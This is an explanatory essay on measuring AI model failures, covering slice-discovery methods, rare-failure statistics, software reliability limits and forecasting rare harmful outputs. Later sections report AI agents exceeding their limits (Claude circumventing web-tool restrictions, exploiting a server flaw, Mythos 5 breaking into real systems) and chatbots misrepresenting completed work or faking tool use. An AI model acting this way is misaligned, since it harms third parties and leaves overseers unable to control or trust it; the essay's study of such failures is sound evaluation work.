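Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, argue that the errors in a slice should have the same cause. Their program, InfEmbed, groups test cases by the training examples that affected them. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test case *z* would change if the model had trained without an example *z*′:

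influence(*z*′, *z*) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss on a case responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. InfEmbed condenses this information into about 100 numbers per test case, so that every training example has similar effects on cases with similar numbers. It then groups the cases with k-means. For each bad slice, it lists the "opponents", the training examples that most increased the loss on that slice.

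In one experiment, researchers added an artificial mark to every training X-ray from one age group. The model did badly on unmarked X-rays from that group. InfEmbed found this slice, and about 80% of the slice's opponents (training images that made the model's predictions on it worse) were marked.

InfEmbed can make errors look very concentrated. A classifier made 475 mistakes on 7,600 news articles, and nine of InfEmbed's slices contained about 92% of the mistakes but only 6% of the articles. But InfEmbed uses a gradient that depends on the correct label, which a new article would not have, so these slices are not identifiable in the sense defined earlier. Wang and colleagues also suspect that a slice of 139 articles, about companies such as Google and Intel, was mislabelled.

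### Counting false findings

Most benchmarks can't measure false findings, because nobody knows all of a real model's weak slices. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) by using artificial pictures. They trained networks to say whether a picture contained a square, but mislabeled certain slices of the training data, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The networks were then wrong almost every time inside those slices and right 99% of the time elsewhere.

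Wang and colleagues ran five programs on a version of this test. Barlow is an earlier method. PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, reduces image features to two dimensions and then clusters the images.

| | Planted slices found | Findings that matched no planted slice |
|---|---|---|
| InfEmbed | 91% | 15% |
| PlaneSpot | 85% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |

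InfEmbed found the most slices and had the highest rate of false findings, though the estimate of that rate is very imprecise. Real slices are probably harder to find, because models rarely fail on every member of a group and succeed almost everywhere else.

### Concepts and human labels

CB-SLICE (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) is a method for concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE picks out the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers, clusters the misclassified cases by their scores on those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that most determine membership.

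To compare the method with others, Konforti and colleagues took the discovered slice that best matched each planted slice and checked its ten most typical members. On Waterbirds, 83% of these members belonged to the planted slice, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. The figures were 84% and 64% on celebrity photographs, and 91% and 86% on pictures of cats and dogs.

In one Waterbirds slice, the model misclassified land birds as water birds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The model correctly classified roughly 80% of land birds on water, so the background alone did not explain its errors.

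CB-SLICE had a considerable advantage in these tests because its list of concepts included the shortcuts. For Waterbirds, the list contained the background as well as 112 features of the birds. The method would work less well on a shortcut that nobody had labeled.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, have a person help with the search. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answers that Montreal is farther north than London. A program could propose similar questions, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes north or south, and a person would say whether each new error fits the pattern. The program learns from these judgements and chooses the next case to ask about.

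In experiments on online comments, the program used features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B and mostly requested labels for the comments it was least sure of. For a slice called "disagree", it identified membership with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, out of 12,504 available. This result came from a neural network that needed careful tuning, and a simpler classifier with the same features reached only 81.0% after 3,500 labels. Slices that share vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, took only a few hundred labels, while "disagree" and "sad" were much harder. People had defined all these slices beforehand, so the experiments measured how many labels a program needs to learn a known slice, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

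### Bad slices by chance

Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on every kind of input, and a program examines 100 separate slices of 20 test cases each. Each slice has a 7.5% chance of containing at least three errors, so about eight slices will show an error rate of 15% or more. The chance that at least one slice will show 20% or more is about 80%.

Retesting the slices on new cases would expose most of these false findings. Each of the eight would have only a 7.5% chance of reaching 15% again, so usually at most one would.

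Some discovery methods include such a check. *SubROC* (2025) searches for subgroups in one part of the data and tests them on another. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of subgroups tested.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges test questions in a tree of skills and flags any skill on which a language model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen level. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of geometry questions that need trigonometry. The method does not correct for the number of skills it tests, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that users allow for this when choosing the level.

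### JANUS

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents JANUS, a procedure for deciding which suspected patterns to report. It does not search for slices. An auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the test cases, such as whether the input is long, without looking at the errors. The auditor also divides the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.

JANUS first calculates, on the discovery set, how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the cases, which keeps the number of each the same. Shuffling breaks any link between the labels and the errors, so any difference in error rate for a decoy arises only by chance.

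Suppose there are *L* real properties and *K* decoys, and that *R* of the properties and *D* of the decoys have a difference of at least τ. Then

estimated share of false findings = (*L*/*K*) × *D* / *R*

For example, 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys might show a difference of at least 25 points. At the decoys' rate of 4%, 10 properties would be expected to produce 0.4 findings by chance, or about 7% of the six. JANUS uses the smallest τ for which this share is at most 10%.

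The properties that pass are then checked on the holdout set. The same group must still have the higher error rate, by at least 10 percentage points, and both groups must have enough cases.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task with a known difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. One table linked the project directly to its code in half of the 160 questions, while the other half required three lookups. The model's error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the direct ones, so the three-lookup questions accounted for 52 of its 58 errors. The difference in error rate was 67 points in the discovery set and 48 in the holdout set.

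JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains and probably reflect the same weakness. The sixth was a lower error rate when the necessary facts came near the ends of the tables.

The next tests used samples from two public benchmarks. Haiku got 44% of 150 questions wrong on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 51% of 115 questions wrong on LongBench v2, which uses long documents. None of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench v2 passed the first stage.

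SliceLine, an older search program, found slices with error rates of up to 57% on MuSiQue and 93% on LongBench v2. Some of these slices may be chance findings. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, the strongest pattern was a 36-point difference in the discovery set, which shrank to 5 points in the holdout set.

### What a negative result can rule out

Haiku's errors may still have been concentrated in parts of the two benchmarks, even though the audits confirmed no patterns. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which half of the cases had a property that raised the error rate. When the property raised it by 15 points, JANUS confirmed the pattern in 9.7% of the simulated MuSiQue audits and 3.8% of the simulated LongBench audits. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the increase was about 36 to 37 points for MuSiQue and 46 to 47 for LongBench.

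These audits are therefore evidence against a very large difference on the tested properties, but they would usually miss a moderate one. They also provide no information about properties they did not test. Small slices are even harder to detect, because a slice the size of model B's (4% of inputs) would contain about six of the 150 MuSiQue questions, and the audit excluded any property that applied to fewer than 10% of them.

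The negative result also held for methods other than JANUS. Repantis and colleagues ran the same data through several standard permutation tests, which compare each difference with those that arise when the errors are shuffled. With the same holdout check, these tests confirmed between two and six patterns in the table-lookup task and none on the public benchmarks. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a common correction for testing many patterns at once, selected the same six patterns as JANUS when set to the same nominal 10% limit.

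JANUS was more prone to false reports. The researchers shuffled the real errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern left was false, and counted how often each method still confirmed at least one:

| | Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS |
|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% |

With few decoys, sometimes hardly any show a large difference, which makes the threshold too low. In a second run of the experiment on LongBench v2, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the rate of false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%. An auditor with a fixed list of properties therefore has little reason to prefer decoys to the standard test. The more useful parts of the procedure are listing the properties in advance and checking them on separate cases.

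### How people read the slices

Even when a program correctly finds images on which a model fails, a person may describe them wrongly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They showed the students groups of 20 photographs of objects such as giraffes and skis. Domino or PlaneSpot had selected some of the groups, and the others were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students had to describe a kind of photograph on which the model did badly.

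The researchers then found photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower than for photographs of that object in general. Of the descriptions from Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

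Slices with a clear theme were no more reliable than others. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two programs. Three students saw each slice, but all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of slices. In one successful case, they all wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza.

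A slice with a clear theme can mislead because these programs favour cases that the model got wrong. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right about 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A program could return only the 10% that the model got wrong, and a user who saw that they all showed zebras with people would conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so every one of its slices can mislead in this way until someone checks correctly classified cases that fit the same description.

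### Slices that are large and easy to name

All these methods work best on slices large enough to stand out in a test set. Spotlight sets a minimum slice size, and CB-SLICE ranks very small slices lower. When Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to 5,000 photographs, they accepted only slices with at least 25 photographs, or 0.5% of the total. EvalTree stops dividing a skill when it has too few questions. These limits are reasonable because small groups produce the most chance findings, but they also exclude real weaknesses.

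Even a fairly large group can be hard to find. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays after mislabelling some of the training images. The affected group made up 20% of each test set of 300. When the program used only the records attached to the images, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the mixture model's tendency to form large clusters and to the many errors outside the affected group. Results improved for every type of input when they raised the group's share to 30%.

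The methods also favour slices that are easy to put into words. Domino can use only the phrases on its list, CB-SLICE needs labelled concepts, and JANUS tests only the properties an auditor proposes. Johnson and colleagues could not check 44 of the 180 descriptions in their study because they found too few matching photographs, so the success rates leave out the rarest groups.

Benchmarks have the same bias. Eyuboglu and colleagues built their planted slices from existing labels, so each one has a name. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticizes most benchmarks for relying on artificial spurious correlations, and offers a set of real object-detector failures that experts have labelled. Domino's 36% success rate therefore applies to slices that people can already name, and the rate could be lower for unfamiliar kinds of failure.

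Finding no bad slices is weak evidence that a model has none, as d'Eon and colleagues warn about Spotlight. A slice that makes up one in 1,000 inputs contributes about ten cases to a random test of 10,000. Collecting 25 would take about 25,000 random test cases, unless the tester knew how to recognise the slice and could look for examples directly.

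## What an average error rate hides about rare, severe failures

Slice discovery programs can't find a slice that makes up one input in 100,000, and its failures barely change the average error rate. Those failures can still do a lot of damage if they are severe and the model has many users. The case for distrusting a low average rests on four claims: ordinary tests are too small to show rare failures, the mix of inputs changes after testing, some errors do far more harm than others, and copies of a model fail together.

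### What a test without failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of queries, and a tester draws *n* queries independently from the same mix that users will send. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a test of *n* independent queries produces no failures, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which a test of that size would have a 5% chance of producing none. When that rate is small, it is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 queries without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

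Suppose a region contains 1 in 100,000 queries, and the model fails on half of them. The model then fails in this region on 1 in 200,000 of all queries. A test of 10,000 queries will include none of these failures about 95% of the time, but a billion queries will produce about 5,000. If one does appear in the test, it adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the measured error rate, and the tester may take it for an ordinary mistake.

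In a larger test of 600,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure from this region rises to 95%. A developer can easily generate that many answers, but grading them is harder. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, it will flag about 60 good answers along with roughly three real failures, and someone will have to read them all.

No test can be large enough to guarantee that a widely used model will never fail. The upper limit on expected failures in *N* future queries is 3*N*/*n*, where *n* is the number of test queries. Keeping that limit below one requires a test more than three times as large as the whole deployment.

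A hundred queries from inside the region would produce about 50 failures, so the sampling problem is most serious for regions nobody has thought to test.

### Limits known from safety-critical software

Engineers reached similar conclusions about aircraft and nuclear plants decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, failures would be ten billion hours apart on average, so a tester would wait an average of about 1.14 million years to see one when running a single copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

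Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone should believe after a test without failures. If the program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A thousand hours of operation without a failure give only a 50% chance of another thousand. The same calculation applies approximately to queries. A model that has handled 10,000 test queries without a failure, and then receives a million a day, has about a 1% chance of getting through its first day without a failure.

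An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from testing. In one version of the calculation, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must already believe before testing that the program has even odds of running 999,000 hours without failure.

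A good record with earlier products is weaker evidence that a new one will be reliable than one might expect. If a development method has met its reliability target *n* times out of *n*, and the observer started with no opinion, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

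Fixing failures as they appear also has diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures less and less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

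These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish even extreme reliability when a system receives few inputs in use and a tester can run them quickly. If a program handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 16 days. A language model can answer many test queries in parallel, so a developer can realistically check for failures as rare as one in a million. But a popular chatbot receives far more than a million queries, and the tester still has to judge every answer. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's output often takes much longer than producing it.

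According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at the strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### When the mix of inputs changes

The 3/*n* limit holds only if the test has the same mix of queries that users send. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

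A limit on how far the mix of inputs can change also limits how high the average error rate can rise. If the inputs are sorted into kinds, and no kind becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in the test, the worst change multiplies the share of the kind with the highest error rate by *w*, then the share of the next highest, and so on until the shares add up to 100%. The new mix then represents only the 1/*w* of the test inputs with the highest error rates, so the highest possible average error rate is the average over that 1/*w*. In finance, this quantity is known as conditional value at risk.

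For *w* = 5, the worst fifth of model B's inputs consists of its bad slice (4% of all inputs, with a 40% error rate) and another 16% with an error rate of about 0.4%. The average is

(0.04 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.0042) / 0.20 ≈ 8.3%

Model A stays at 2% whatever the mix.

| No kind becomes more common than | Worst possible error rate, model A | Worst possible error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (no change) | 2% | 2% |
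| 2× | 2% | 3.6% |
| 5× | 2% | 8.3% |
| 25× | 2% | 40% |

The average error rate alone tells us only that a change in the inputs can raise the rate to at most *w* times its current value. If the average is 2% and *w* is 5, that limit is 10%. How close a model can come to the limit depends on how concentrated its errors are among the kinds of input that the change could affect.

This is a worst case, and a real change may just as well bring more inputs that the model handles easily. The choice of *w* is also largely a guess. A small value is hard to defend when misuse is deliberate, because an attacker who discovers a region that holds 1 in 100,000 queries can send only queries from that region. For that attacker, *w* is 100,000 and the failure rate is 50%. If users start to send a kind of input that the test did not include, no value of *w* describes the change.

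### Errors that do more harm than others

An average error rate counts a misspelt name and a fatal dose of medicine as one error each. In Littlewood and Strigini's example from air traffic control, a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, and some kinds of wrong output may be worse than either. Total downtime would not show these differences in danger.

Average harm, which weights each error by its cost, is hard to estimate reliably when disasters are rare. Suppose a model makes ordinary mistakes on 2% of queries, each costing $1, and causes a disaster costing $10 million on one query in a million. The true average cost is $10.02 per query. But 99% of tests with 10,000 queries will contain no disaster and will produce an estimate of around two cents. Nearly all of the other 1% will produce an estimate of about $1,000.

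An overall error rate can hide a rare, serious category of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The four most common, which were fabricating facts, misrepresenting completed work, concealing uncertainty and misreporting the use of tools, made up 72% of everything the graders flagged. Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, at 3.7 cases per 100,000 responses, made up about 0.3%. If its rate doubled, the total would rise by about 0.3%, much less than ordinary variation in the other categories.

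Williams and colleagues did not rank the categories by severity, so their figures don't show whether the worst errors are also the most concentrated. The figures are still a good reason to report serious categories separately, as OpenAI does.

### Copies that fail together

The 3/*n* limit also assumes that test cases are independent, and many tests break that assumption by including several versions of the same scenario. If a test has groups of *m* related cases, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, the variance of the measured error rate is larger than for independent cases by a factor called the design effect:

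1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective size of the test. Suppose a test has 10,000 cases made from 1,000 scenarios, each written in ten ways. If the correlation ρ between versions of a scenario is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, and the test is equivalent to about 1,800 independent cases. If all ten versions always succeed or fail together, it is equivalent to only 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score is 0.3%, instead of the 0.03% that 10,000 independent cases would give.

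Clustered standard errors allow for this without requiring anyone to know ρ. They add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

standard error = (1/*n*) √ Σ_groups (Σ_cases (*e*ᵢ − *ē*))²

Here *e*ᵢ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *ē* is the average. The method works well with many groups and a fair number of errors. It is useless after a perfect score, because every deviation is zero and so is the standard error. The data then contain no information about ρ, so a cautious tester would count scenarios instead of cases.

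Failures in use can also depend on one another. For example, 1,000 clinics might each use prescribing software that has a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous fault each day. If the faults are independent, about one clinic a day has a fault, and more than ten almost never do. If every clinic runs the same model and the same event triggers the fault everywhere, all 1,000 clinics fail at once, about once every three years. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but emergency services could cope only with the first.

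Butler and Finelli examined a popular attempt to make failures independent, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then has about a one in 100 million chance of failing within an hour. If the failures are not independent, they estimate that this chance could be anywhere from zero to around 1%.

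Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Other researchers found the same in later experiments.

Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to differences in difficulty between inputs, which also make language models' errors overlap. Error concentration therefore undermines backup systems. Suppose two separately built models both have model B's error rates, and their errors are independent within each kind of input. Both will be wrong on

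0.04 × 0.40² + 0.96 × 0.0042² ≈ 0.64%

of inputs. Two models like A would both be wrong on 0.04%, which is 16 times less often.

Testing for such dependence runs into the same sampling problem. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would estimate three joint failures per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

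Shared failures have an advantage, since a developer who finds one can correct every copy at once. Because a language model's answers are partly random, its copies also don't always fail together. Littlewood and Strigini add that using several versions improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently.

### Replaying ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast the failure rates of new models from conversations with older ones, and checked the forecasts against the rates observed after release. They took real conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next response, and another model graded it for each kind of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were a random sample of ordinary use, they could use the share of bad responses directly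 as a forecast of the rate after release.

The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, and used the roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 to check the forecasts. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour across 60 forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing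 had changed since GPT-5.2.

Williams and colleagues made comparisons with the previous model's rates and with OpenAI's "challenging prompts". These prompts are real queries chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only disallowed content such as harassment or extremism.

| | Simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the direction of large changes (1.5× or more) in disallowed content | 12 of 13 (92%) | Challenging prompts: 7 of 13 (54%) |
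| Predicted the direction of all changes in disallowed content | 20 of 27 | Challenging prompts: 16 of 27 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Challenging prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 | Previous model's rates: 9 of 20 |
| The same, for categories that changed by 1.5× or more | 8 of 11 | Previous model's rates: 3 of 11 |

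The challenging prompts missed six large changes in the real rate, three of them in extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show whether the real rate had risen or fallen. On the ten large changes outside extremism, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven.

The simulation did not beat the previous model's rates overall (*p* = 0.66). It did better on the categories that changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which those will be. OpenAI also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team looked at the results.

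The simulation's worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences could plausibly have a strong effect on calculator hacking because it depends on a tool.

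Changes in what users asked about mattered less. The researchers had GPT-5.4 respond both to GPT-5.2's conversations and to its own, in the same simulated environment. They concluded that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Even forecasts based on conversations from 2023 and 2024, taken from the public collection WildChat, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent conversations. This is some evidence that ordinary shifts in use are much milder than the worst case, at least between similar versions of a chatbot. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold when a new model can do things its predecessor could not.

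A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a larger sample can't remove this bias. Using real conversations also helps with this problem. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of traditional tests.

Very rare failures can still go undetected. The researchers ran an automated audit of the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to look for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the audit had at least a 95% chance of catching every new kind that occurred in 0.00286% or more of responses (about 1 in 35,000). It found no new kinds. A behaviour just below that threshold would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion responses.

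Little evidence so far supports the assumption that the audit will detect any behaviour that occurs ten times. The main evidence is that a similar audit would have caught calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that targeted tests remain better for rare, severe risks.

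### Claude's unintended actions

Some recent failures of AI agents seem to cluster in a situation that a monitor could recognise, when the agent meets a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases where Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. It exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

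A refused request or a demand for payment usually shows up in an agent's log, so "the agent has just met a restriction" could serve as a slice. But these cases don't show how high the error rate in that slice is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Claude may meet thousands of restrictions and respect nearly all of them. The review also started with cybersecurity tests and then moved to other runs with possible internet access, so it was bound to find cases of this sort first.

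In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. They involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But when researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

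The two rates are not strictly comparable. The 481 million transcripts came from many models, and most of them probably offered no opportunity for such an attack. Anthropic also designed the simulation around a known failure. Still, the average over all transcripts did not indicate how Mythos 5 would behave in that situation.

A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also produced a high rate. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the plausible range for the true rate is about 11% to 35%. All 43 runs came from one evaluation, so they provide little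 information about other situations.

Severe failures might have milder versions that occur often enough to serve as a warning, and the September investigation partly supports this. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the two faults the investigation identified, a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. But its checks before release did not show that Mythos 5 would go this far.

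### When the average is a good guide

An average error rate is most reliable when failures are common. If a test contains *k* independent failures, the standard error of the estimated rate is roughly 1/√*k* of the rate itself, which is 7% for 200 failures and 50% for four. Even a precise rate for one model may not hold for the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of two common kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT barely changed. Concealing uncertainty went from 244 to 247 cases per 100,000 responses, and misrepresenting completed work went from 256 to 259. Over the same period, misreporting the use of tools more than tripled, from 65 to 207.

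The test cases also have to resemble the inputs the model receives in use, or the errors have to be spread evenly enough that the difference doesn't matter. If no kind of input has more than twice the average error rate, no change in the mix of those kinds can more than double the average. A developer can check this only for kinds of input that someone has already identified.

Some uses meet all these conditions. Suppose a company has a model sort its incoming mail, and the model sends 2% of messages to the wrong department whatever their subject. A clerk spends about a minute fixing each mistake. The company can calculate from the average error rate alone that it should expect about 200 minutes of extra work for every 10,000 messages.

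## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from a limited set of queries

A test can show how close a model came to failing even if the model never fails. Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot that has a 2% chance of complying with ten of them and almost no chance of complying with the rest. If the developer collects one answer per request, there is an 82% chance that the model refuses every time. The developer could still identify those ten requests by measuring how likely the model is to comply with each one.

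### Elicitation probability

A query's elicitation probability *p* is the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. Sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour gives a direct estimate of *p*, but takes a lot of compute.

Jones and colleagues mostly used a method that takes less compute. They wrote one specific harmful sentence for each topic and multiplied the probabilities the model gave to its successive tokens. This takes a single pass through the model and can measure a probability of one in a billion. But it leaves out every other way of giving the same information, so it can greatly understate the chance of a harmful answer.

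### Three measures of risk

Suppose users send *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest of the *n* probabilities.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

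The measures can differ a lot, depending on how concentrated the risk is. Here are two hypothetical deployments of 100,000 queries:

| | Worst-query risk | Share of queries above 50% | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query at 90%, the rest at zero | 90% | 0.001% | 90% |
| Every query at 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0 | 63% |

In the second deployment, a bad output is more likely than not, even though no single query is likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues saw this in their data, where aggregate risk was sometimes high despite a low probability for every query.

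### The Gumbel-tail method

All three forecasts depend on the top of the distribution. Let *Q*ₚ(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of *Q*ₚ(1,000), but estimating *Q*ₚ(100,000) requires extrapolating beyond the values seen in the test.

The method first converts each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The inner logarithm spreads out very small probabilities. The outer one lets the score grow without limit as *p* approaches 1, so an extrapolated score never corresponds to a probability above 100%.

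Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, explains why the highest scores might follow a simple pattern. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, which has a location μ and a scale β. The share of a Gumbel distribution that lies above ψ is

*S*(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)

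where the approximation holds for large ψ. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

with *a* = −1/β and *b* = μ/β. The same line describes the tail of the original scores if their maximum follows a Gumbel curve. Let *Q* be the score that one query in *n* exceeds. Then *S*(*Q*) = 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *aQ* + *b*, and

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The method estimates *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, calculates *Q* for a larger *n*, and converts *Q* back into a probability, exp(−e^(−*Q*)).

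For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.001. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so a tenfold increase in *n* multiplied the logarithm by ¾. A straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase does the same:

| One query in | log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
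| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast for one query in 100,000 is therefore about 2%. Simply multiplying the probability by ten at each step would have given 10%, and more than 100% a little later. (The formula printed in Jones and colleagues' paper has log *n* − *b* in place of log *n* + *b*, a slip that would turn the 2% into 99%.)

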